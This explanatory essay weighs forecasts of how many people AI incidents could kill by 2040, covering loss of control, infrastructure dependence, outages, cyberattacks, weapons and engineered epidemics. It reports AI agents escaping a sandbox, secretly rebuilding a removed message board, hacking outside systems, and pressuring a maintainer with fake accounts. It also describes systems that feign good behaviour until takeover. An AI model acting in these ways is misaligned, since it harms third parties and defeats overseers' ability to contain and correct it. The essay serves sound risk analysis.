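Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop highly capable AI systems, drew more public attention in 2026 than any other pathway. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

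Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and was not clearly on track to have one.

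Neither post explained in detail how the deaths would come about. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a fuller account that same week when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The argument of Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, has five steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research entirely. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.
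2. Automated researchers build better automated researchers, fast enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months could then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
3. Developers train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and this leads some agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks.
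4. Developers build superintelligence before they have solved that problem.
5. People lose control of it permanently, and most of them could die.

The second step has a threshold, as epidemics do. Progress speeds up if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the automated researchers' output, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain, but thinks the loop might be strong enough for progress to speed up. For the third step, he points to recent incidents. The models that broke out of their test environments that summer are evidence that systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but not that a system would do so as part of a lasting plan to gain power.

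Christiano put the risk, apparently of an irreversible loss of control rather than of deaths, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply about 11.5% for the second and third years combined, or nearly 6% a year, so he expected the risk to grow. To be consistent, his forecast for such a loss of control by 2040 would have to be at least 15%. His forecast for a million deaths would be lower unless every such loss of control killed that many people.

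Other well-known estimates also cover different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Hinton has called all such figures wild guesses, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and Christiano says he means his own only as a rough indication of how big he thinks the problem is.

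Christiano's argument is about the systems that automated research would produce rather than current ones, and it allows for a very short time between the two. A common objection is that current systems can't do any of this. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown.

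Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, dismisses the scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. That charge of self-interest is hard to apply to Coxon, who left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). His departure makes his sincerity more credible but doesn't show whether he is right.

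The last step has the least support. The usual argument is that a powerful system might take what people need to live, or remove people who could stop it, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation can be useful to a system, but say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. Coxon himself wrote later in September that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Believers reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair point about details, but the comparison assumes that the system would be working against people.

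### Many services on one model

In the fourth pathway, hospitals, power grids, water companies and banks come to rely on the same AI model, or on a few models from the same supplier. To save money, they let their manual procedures lapse. A faulty update or an unusual input then makes the model fail everywhere at once, without an attacker or an AI system with goals of its own. Because each service depends on the others, every breakdown makes the rest harder to repair.

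AI systems are more likely to fail at the same time if they share a model. If ten utilities use unrelated systems that fail independently, each on one day in a hundred, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same model and every failure is a failure of that model, the chance is 1 in 100. Sienicki and Sienicki cite shared models and infrastructure as a reason AI failures might not stay isolated.

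Experts in the Delphi study described how this dependence could build up. One expected millions of AI agents, whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, to become so essential that people could not "just turn it off". Another thought catastrophe possible if national infrastructure or defence relied on fragile AI components without a backup. Years earlier, Christiano made a related argument, reported by Fortune (2023), that civilisation could be at risk once society could no longer function without AI, because a powerful system might then stop serving its creators' interests.

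Solving alignment would not remove this danger. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or a malfunction. They argue that even if every system had the right goals, malfunctions might occasionally occur, because nobody can rule them out in advance.

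The main objection is that people repair damaged systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Most of the affected organisations recovered within days, and nobody has linked the failure to deaths on anything near the scale in dispute. One Delphi expert compared large AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, which do great damage but which a prepared society can recover from.

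The weak point in this pathway is therefore how long an outage would last. About 8,500 people die on an average day in the United States, so a million additional deaths there would require the death rate to double for nearly four months. Even a nationwide outage of a few days would fall far short of that. Those who take this pathway seriously reply that CrowdStrike's customers still had staff who knew how to restart their machines by hand, and that heavy reliance on AI could leave fewer such people. A million deaths would still require many separate organisations to have dismissed those staff, and improvised repairs to fail for months.

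### Why rapid progress raises the risk

Rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, as LEAP's forecasters argued. Sienicki and Sienicki write this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. The formula summarises the argument but doesn't prove it, because neither quantity has agreed units and a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin of safety. In Christiano's scenario, for example, most of a decade's progress would arrive in six months, and few legislatures could pass a law in time.

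Progress also spreads dangerous abilities to more people, especially when companies publish models that anyone can download and modify. Suppose that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 0.1% with a thousand such people and 63% with a million, even though nobody has become more malicious. One Delphi expert argued that once such capabilities spread, containing them becomes infeasible.

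Competition is the third reason, and it was central to Coxon's resignation. According to Stanciuc, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure on them, not fake, and said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it fails to control its models' risks. The company said in 2026 that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

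One Delphi expert argued that every AI company has a reason to hurry and spend too little on safety, because a developer could earn trillions of dollars by automating the whole economy but would never have to pay for causing human extinction. In this expert's view, each company's carelessness also endangers the staff of the others. Another expert compared AI developers to car and chemical companies that had sold products they knew to be harmful.

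Some experts thought this problem easier to solve than the others. One proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company that would set minimum standards and police its members. All developers have an interest in avoiding an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. The expert was less certain that such cooperation would work between countries.

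Rules about public releases might also fail to cover much of the danger. A commenter on Christiano's statement argued that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any release. On that view, a developer could deploy a system irresponsibly by using it for its own research, even without offering it to customers.

### A small toll or a total one

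Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone dies, so his chance of a million deaths or more must also be above 10%, but he did not say how far above. Some people who fear loss of control would add very little to their extinction estimate, because they think extinction is more likely than a disaster that kills at least a million people and leaves survivors. A forecaster who gave 12% to a million deaths or more and 10% to extinction would give only 2% to every toll in between.

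Those who expect a million deaths or more argue that if an AI system tried to take control too early, people would shut it down and few or no people would die. A system that could plan would therefore have reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. If it did succeed, nobody could stop the killing at one million deaths or at a hundred million. On this view, the death tolls from early failures would be a poor guide to the size of the final disaster.

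This argument depends on a single AI system, or a group acting together, being far more capable than everyone who opposes it. One Delphi expert thought this would not happen in the next five years. The expert expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit or the smooth running of a power grid, and therefore more small and medium-sized harms. The expert associated an all-or-nothing outcome, either safety or catastrophe, with a single superintelligence. If several AI systems were similarly strong and some worked for human defenders, a struggle for control could also last for years and kill millions, as wars do.

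The small-or-total argument does not apply to the other three pathways. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that extinction needs a separate explanation, because people live far apart in very different conditions and some could adapt even after a global disaster. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and countries have a limited number of warheads. An epidemic or a nuclear war could therefore kill millions or billions and still leave survivors. Extinction would probably require something that kept pursuing the survivors or permanently destroyed the conditions they needed to live.

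## The case for ten thousand deaths or fewer

People who expect the worst incident to kill ten thousand people or fewer generally accept that some AI failures will be deadly. They argue that most of the failures forecasters expect would harm a limited number of people before someone stopped them. They also think the first serious disasters will lead governments and companies to prevent larger ones. None of the surveys asked anyone to defend ten thousand as a ceiling, so this case draws on the causes forecasters named, the reasons they gave, and the record of comparable disasters that didn't involve AI.

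### Outages and broken infrastructure

When a failure does not spread by itself, a simple product gives the approximate toll:

D = N × h × T

N is the number of people exposed, h is the number of extra deaths per exposed person per day, and T is the number of days until people restore the service or escape the danger. N grows during an epidemic, but in a power cut it stays the same however many people die.

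Errors in critical infrastructure were among the causes LEAP's forecasters named most often, and past power cuts give a rough idea of h.

| Power cut | People affected | Duration | Deaths | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | 8 million | 29 hours | about 90 | 9 |
| Texas, February 2021 | about 10 million | 3 days | 246 | 8 |
| Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, September 2017 to February 2018 | 3.3 million | over 5 months | about 2,975 | 6 |

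The Texas toll is the official count. Estimates based on excess deaths reach about 700, which would raise the rate to 23. In Puerto Rico, the storm itself caused some of the deaths and engineers restored power gradually, so the rate among people still without power is hard to estimate.

At 10 deaths per million people per day without power, ten thousand deaths would require a billion person-days of outage, such as 50 million people for 20 days or the whole United States for three. A million deaths would require a hundred times as much, or nearly ten months without power for the entire country.

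Engineers have usually restored large grids much faster than that. The New York outage was part of a blackout that hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada after a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. Most of them had power again within two days. In July 2012, a grid failure in India cut power to about 620 million people, and engineers restored most of the supply within a day.

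For an AI error to kill more than ten thousand people this way, recovery would have to fail too. The error might destroy equipment such as large transformers, which can take manufacturers two years to deliver, or it might strike after utilities had lost the staff who could run the network by hand. Texas came close to a long blackout in 2021, when its operators were within five minutes of losing the whole grid. Restarting it could have taken weeks. At the same death rate, four weeks without power would have killed about 7,000 of the 26 million people the grid serves. The United States has three largely separate grids, which makes a national blackout unlikely, but utilities would weaken that protection if they ran all three with the same AI system.

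Dams are an exception to this argument because their failure can kill thousands of people within hours. When the Banqiao dam and others nearby collapsed in China in August 1975, the floods drowned about 26,000 people by the official count, and hunger and disease probably killed many more afterwards. An AI system that mismanaged the floodgates above a large city could kill more than ten thousand people in a night if the evacuation also failed. The death toll would be limited by the number of people downstream who couldn't leave in time, which for some dams is very large.

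### Cyberattacks

Malicious software can spread from computer to computer like an epidemic without causing many deaths, because most infected computers do nothing that keeps anyone alive. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and made English hospitals cancel some 19,000 appointments. A later study found no increase in deaths at the affected hospitals.

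Cyberattacks on hospitals have killed people. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay, killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. Including patients outside Medicare would raise that figure, but ten thousand deaths is about 150 times the higher estimate, which covers six years of separate attacks.

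Most of the extra harm that LEAP's experts expect from AI-assisted cybercrime is financial. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much Americans would report losing to it in 2031, and the median expert said $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many respondents thought deception through deepfakes and personalised messages would drive the losses. Fraud losses are a poor guide to how many people an attack could kill.

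A cyberattack would probably need to cause physical destruction to kill ten thousand people. In 2017 intruders tampered with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down without hurting anyone, but failures at such sites can kill thousands. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed nearly 3,800 people by one official count and more than 15,000 by other estimates. Gas thins out as it spreads, which limits how many people a single leak can kill, so a much higher toll would require leaks at several plants beside crowded cities.

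Until recently, attackers had to study each plant's equipment separately, which took skilled people months. If AI agents could do that work for many sites at once, the time and skill required would limit attackers less. The death toll would then depend on whether the plants kept safety devices that no computer could override.

### Military systems

A conventional weapon kills people within its reach, and an army has to aim and fire another to kill more. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly tracked it as climbing. They shot it down and killed all 290 people on board, but the deaths were limited to that one aircraft.

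Killing ten thousand people would take more than 30 such mistakes, or more than 60 strikes like the one on the school in Minab. Those who expect a low toll think commanders would notice the problem long before the toll got that high. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because AI also speeds up the choice of targets. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day, officers approve all of them, and 5% are errors that kill 20 civilians each. The errors would kill 1,000 people a day and ten thousand in ten days. If one software flaw caused them all, they would count as a single incident because of their shared origin.

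Ten days is not long for a wartime military to discover a pattern of errors, especially where it has no observers on the ground. The limit therefore depends on whether officers check targets beforehand and investigate the results afterwards. It also holds only if the fighting stays conventional, since nuclear retaliation could kill millions.

### Transport and medicine

Deaths are most firmly limited in transport, because a vehicle can kill only the people aboard it and those it hits, and crashes are hard to miss. The deadliest aviation accident, a runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in March 1977, killed 583 people. Seventeen accidents of that size would kill just under ten thousand. Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, which came less than five months after the first.

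The danger would be a fault that appeared in a whole fleet at once. If a software update reached a million moving cars and one in a hundred then had a fatal crash, ten thousand people would die before anyone could issue a recall. To avoid this, manufacturers can send an update to a small share of vehicles first and wait before updating the rest. An incident of that size would happen only if a company skipped this step, or if the fault stayed hidden until a particular date or signal triggered it everywhere.

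In medicine, the death toll is usually limited because a device or doctor treats one patient at a time. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, partly because of software errors, and at least three of them died. The injuries were severe enough for hospitals to suspect the machine, though the manufacturer resisted the idea at first.

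AI tools are easier to copy than radiation machines, and their mistakes can be harder to see. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases in practice. Doctors could still recognise sepsis themselves, so under the "but for" test the tool caused a death only where doctors had relaxed their own checks because of it.

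A flaw that looked like ordinary illness could kill far more people before anyone found it. A scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration and several colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Such cases are often fatal, so the drug probably killed tens of thousands of people, most of whom seemed to have had an ordinary heart attack.

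AI medical advice could do the same. If a model advised 100 million patients and raised each one's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, it would kill ten thousand people, and no hospital would see more than a few additional deaths. LEAP's summary does not name medicine among the expected causes. That may be a gap in the forecasts, since such an incident needs only a popular product and poor records of what happened to its users.

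### How quickly institutions adopt AI

All of these limits depend on how much critical work people hand over to AI, and how fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think organisations, professions and regulators will take time to change around it. Their example is medicine, where drugs discovered faster with AI would still need years of clinical trials.

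Their argument is about AI's effects in general, and applying it to death tolls is an inference. If hospitals and utilities adopt AI slowly, N grows slowly, and faults can appear while few people depend on the system. A utility that tries a program in one town for two years puts fewer people at risk than one that installs it everywhere in a month.

Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the formula, resilience mostly reduces T and h, through trained staff, spare equipment and hospitals that can work without their computers. The low-toll view therefore depends partly on spending that governments and companies have not yet committed to.

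They also doubt that AI will soon do AI research on its own. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, messy tasks. Two announcements that September suggested faster progress. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Both accounts can be right, because a mathematical proof is easy to check compared with most research. It is still uncertain how much of AI research can be turned into tasks with easily checked results.

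Slow adoption offers little protection against people or systems that don't need permission. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, and its developer can use it for research even earlier. Armies under pressure also adopt AI quickly, as the American campaign in Iran showed. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when someone misuses a model.

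### Smaller disasters as warnings

The second half of the case concerns what people would do after the first serious incidents. When LEAP asked about a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, some forecasters answered that warning events would lead governments to mandate protections before the toll could get that high. Their argument requires four things to happen in order:

1. A smaller disaster of the same kind comes first.
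2. People recognise what caused it.
3. Governments or companies act before a larger one.
4. The measures work against the larger one too.

These forecasters were explaining why AI might not kill 830 million people. Keeping the worst incident below ten thousand deaths is much harder, because the warning has to come from an event that kills at most a few thousand people. A disaster with 50,000 deaths could be the warning that prevents a far larger one, but the low-toll forecast would already be wrong.

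Commercial aviation is the best example of this process working. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it control of the national airspace. After later crashes, regulators required devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or to other aircraft. Worldwide, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

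The aviation industry was unusually good at learning from crashes, for several reasons. Everyone could see that a crash had happened, flight recorders preserved much of the evidence, and investigators independent of the airline published what they found. Regulators could also ground every aircraft of the same design.

Brazil also had a warning about its mining dams, with much worse results. In November 2015 a dam holding back mining waste near Mariana, owned by a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP, collapsed and killed 19 people. Federal officials tightened some rules, but a stricter law stalled in the state legislature. In January 2019 a Vale dam of the same basic type collapsed at Brumadinho, in the same state, and killed 270. An inspection company working for Vale had certified it as stable four months earlier. The state passed the stricter law the month after the collapse.

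In Brazil the first two conditions held, because a smaller disaster had come first and engineers knew how that type of dam fails. But the response was too weak, and the inspection that should have caught the danger gave false reassurance. A warning therefore helps most when someone can stop the dangerous activity and has little to lose by doing so.

### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave AI developers and governments an early test of this kind. Neither killed anyone.

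In the first, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment without internet access. AI agents escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that might help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed autonomous hacks by their own models around the same time, but those models already had internet access.

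The warning-incident argument depends on people noticing small signs, and people at OpenAI missed several. Muncaster (2026) recounts in *OpenAI* that agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet in May. On 5 July a security team removed their message board without knowing it existed, and within three days the agents made another. An investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that 1,206 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages, and over 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot", although the agents' activity in May had been a smaller warning two months earlier.

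The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. On 28 July its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the problem about an hour after discovering it. They had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do.

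In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its model's conduct severe. The institute discovered its own incident six days after news of the OpenAI breach became public, which suggests that even specialists may have little time to apply a lesson from elsewhere.

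The institute then strengthened its monitoring and the barriers around its tests. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Tests had also suggested that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

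OpenAI's response was substantial, because delaying its most important training run meant giving up something valuable, but it was also short. The company released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. In the same week its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Aviation could learn from crashes partly because airlines had to report them. Axios quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, saying that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

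Congress reacted quickly at first. By 23 July, House members had introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declined to attend, the Republican senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports that a legal advocacy group had just sued to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, a suit OpenAI said had no merit. By December, members of a House subcommittee were suggesting that existing law might be enough (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

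The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they then agreed to do:

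- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so they address what went wrong in July. But the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, and the companies can withdraw. The inspection at Brumadinho is a reason to ask who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether they can stop a company from using a model they consider unsafe.

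The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Its officials have also resisted slowing development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

The summer's record on the four conditions is mixed. Smaller incidents did come first and killed no one, and investigators identified the causes within weeks. Companies and the government acted within months, faster than Congress did after the Grand Canyon collision. But most of their measures have yet to take effect, and it is unknown whether they would stop a more capable system. The incidents also tested only one kind of danger, and better barriers around hacking tests would do nothing about a faulty medical model or a dam.

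### Replies to the low-toll view

One reply is that some catastrophes have no smaller version, such as a takeover by a system that had behaved well until then, or a pandemic that begins with the first release of a dangerous pathogen. The July incidents weaken this reply a little, because the agents acted openly enough that people caught them long before they could do serious damage. But the agents were trying to finish a test, so they had no reason to wait for a better moment.

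*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It argues that analysts have not even thought of many of the ways AI could cause great harm, and proposes that they systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios so that they have something to assign probabilities to. The low-toll case is open to this objection because it uses past events as yardsticks. The blackouts of 2003 and 2021 happened in societies where people still knew how to run a grid without AI, so their death rates may not hold in 2040. Inventing scenarios can also mislead analysts, however, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

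Another reply is that governments may respond too slowly, or to the wrong thing. LEAP's median expert gave even odds that the first event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, if it comes by 2050, will come by 2035. An event in 2035 would leave about five years before the end of 2040, longer than Congress took to create an aviation agency and longer than the gap between Brazil's two dam collapses. But governments would still have to act in that time, and rapid AI progress would make rules written for the first incident go out of date sooner.

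Finally, many small failures can add up to a large toll, but this is consistent with the low-toll view, which is about single events. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) presents a harder problem for that view. It describes a series of AI-caused harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible.

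The same can happen with physical failures, because h is not fixed. Suppose a power cut kills 10 people per million per day while hospitals are working, and 30 when an unrelated software fault has closed many of them. A week-long power cut affecting 50 million people would kill 3,500 in the first case and 10,500 in the second.

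## Evidence on whether AI makes a deadly epidemic more likely

An epidemic is the most widely discussed way for a small group to kill a million people, and most of the limits that keep other death tolls down do not apply to it. The dispute is over whether AI makes such an epidemic more likely.

If AI adds little to what a person can already find on the internet, most epidemics from engineered pathogens would fail the "but for" test, and a forecast of a million deaths would have to rest on war, loss of control or dependence. If AI adds a lot, it is hard to argue that deaths would stay below ten thousand, because an epidemic that took hold could pass that number within weeks.

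### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is ten times the low camp's maximum of 10,000 deaths and a tenth of a million. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

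The median expert put the chance of a deadly epidemic at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how that forecast would change if AI gained each of 13 abilities. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most respondents thought AI would not pass that test until after 2030. Williams and colleagues ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. The condition for the higher forecast was therefore met before the study came out, at least five years earlier than most respondents expected.

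The experts also considered a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. Their median forecast for that world was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were both in place. The first is that developers keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). The second is that the law in major economies requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The first safeguard fails if a developer publishes a highly capable model for anyone to download.

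Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar figures by another method. Righetti's model multiplies estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them the authorities would fail to stop, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. The model covers only individuals and very small groups, so it leaves out states and laboratory accidents.

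Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% without further help from AI, and at about 1.0% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people then grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because Righetti assumed that people without specialist training are less likely to try. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

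All these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher estimate is 0.15% to 13% a year. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Righetti worked on both.

### From yearly rates to 2040

If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over the 14 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2040, the experts' baseline of 0.3% a year gives a chance of about 4% (1 − 0.997¹⁴), and their forecast of 1.5% a year if AI matches top virologists gives about 19% (1 − 0.985¹⁴).

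These totals include epidemics that would have happened without AI. The last column of the table isolates AI's contribution by subtracting the baseline from the yearly chance and converting only the increase. All the 2040 figures are inferred.

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Chance by the end of 2040 | Chance of an epidemic due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | 0.3% | 4% | – |
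| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 19% | 16% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% | 16% | 13% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 5% | 1% |
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 2% | – |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% | 13% | 11% |
| Righetti's reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 1% | – |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 0.6% | 8% | 7% |

The last column may be slightly too low for Williams and colleagues, because their baseline was a forecast for 2028 and already included any AI risk the experts expected by then.

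*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly risks from a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The biosecurity experts' answers implied a yearly risk of 0.18% up to 2030 and 0.35% from 2030 to 2050, though there were only 14 of these experts. If the risk does roughly double after 2030, the table's figures, which are based on a constant rate for simplicity, are too low. Better vaccines and stricter screening could instead make them too high.

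Righetti gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an attack that becomes an epidemic. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is one million, so about half of such epidemics would kill at least a million people. Halving the yearly rates for 100,000 deaths, in the scenario where half of non-experts can make a virus, gives about a 6% chance of a million deaths due to AI by 2040 without the safeguards, and less than 1% with them. Both figures combine two studies that use different definitions, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

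Righetti also expresses the risk as an average, which rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000 with AI's help. In nearly every year the toll would be zero, and in the rare year with an epidemic it would probably be in the hundreds of thousands or millions, so the average of 14,000 doesn't support those who expect about ten thousand deaths.

### Trials with novices

These forecasts assume that test scores translate into practical ability. The largest public trial of that assumption took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with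 safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructor and no written procedure. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

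The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it.

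Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better than those without it on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

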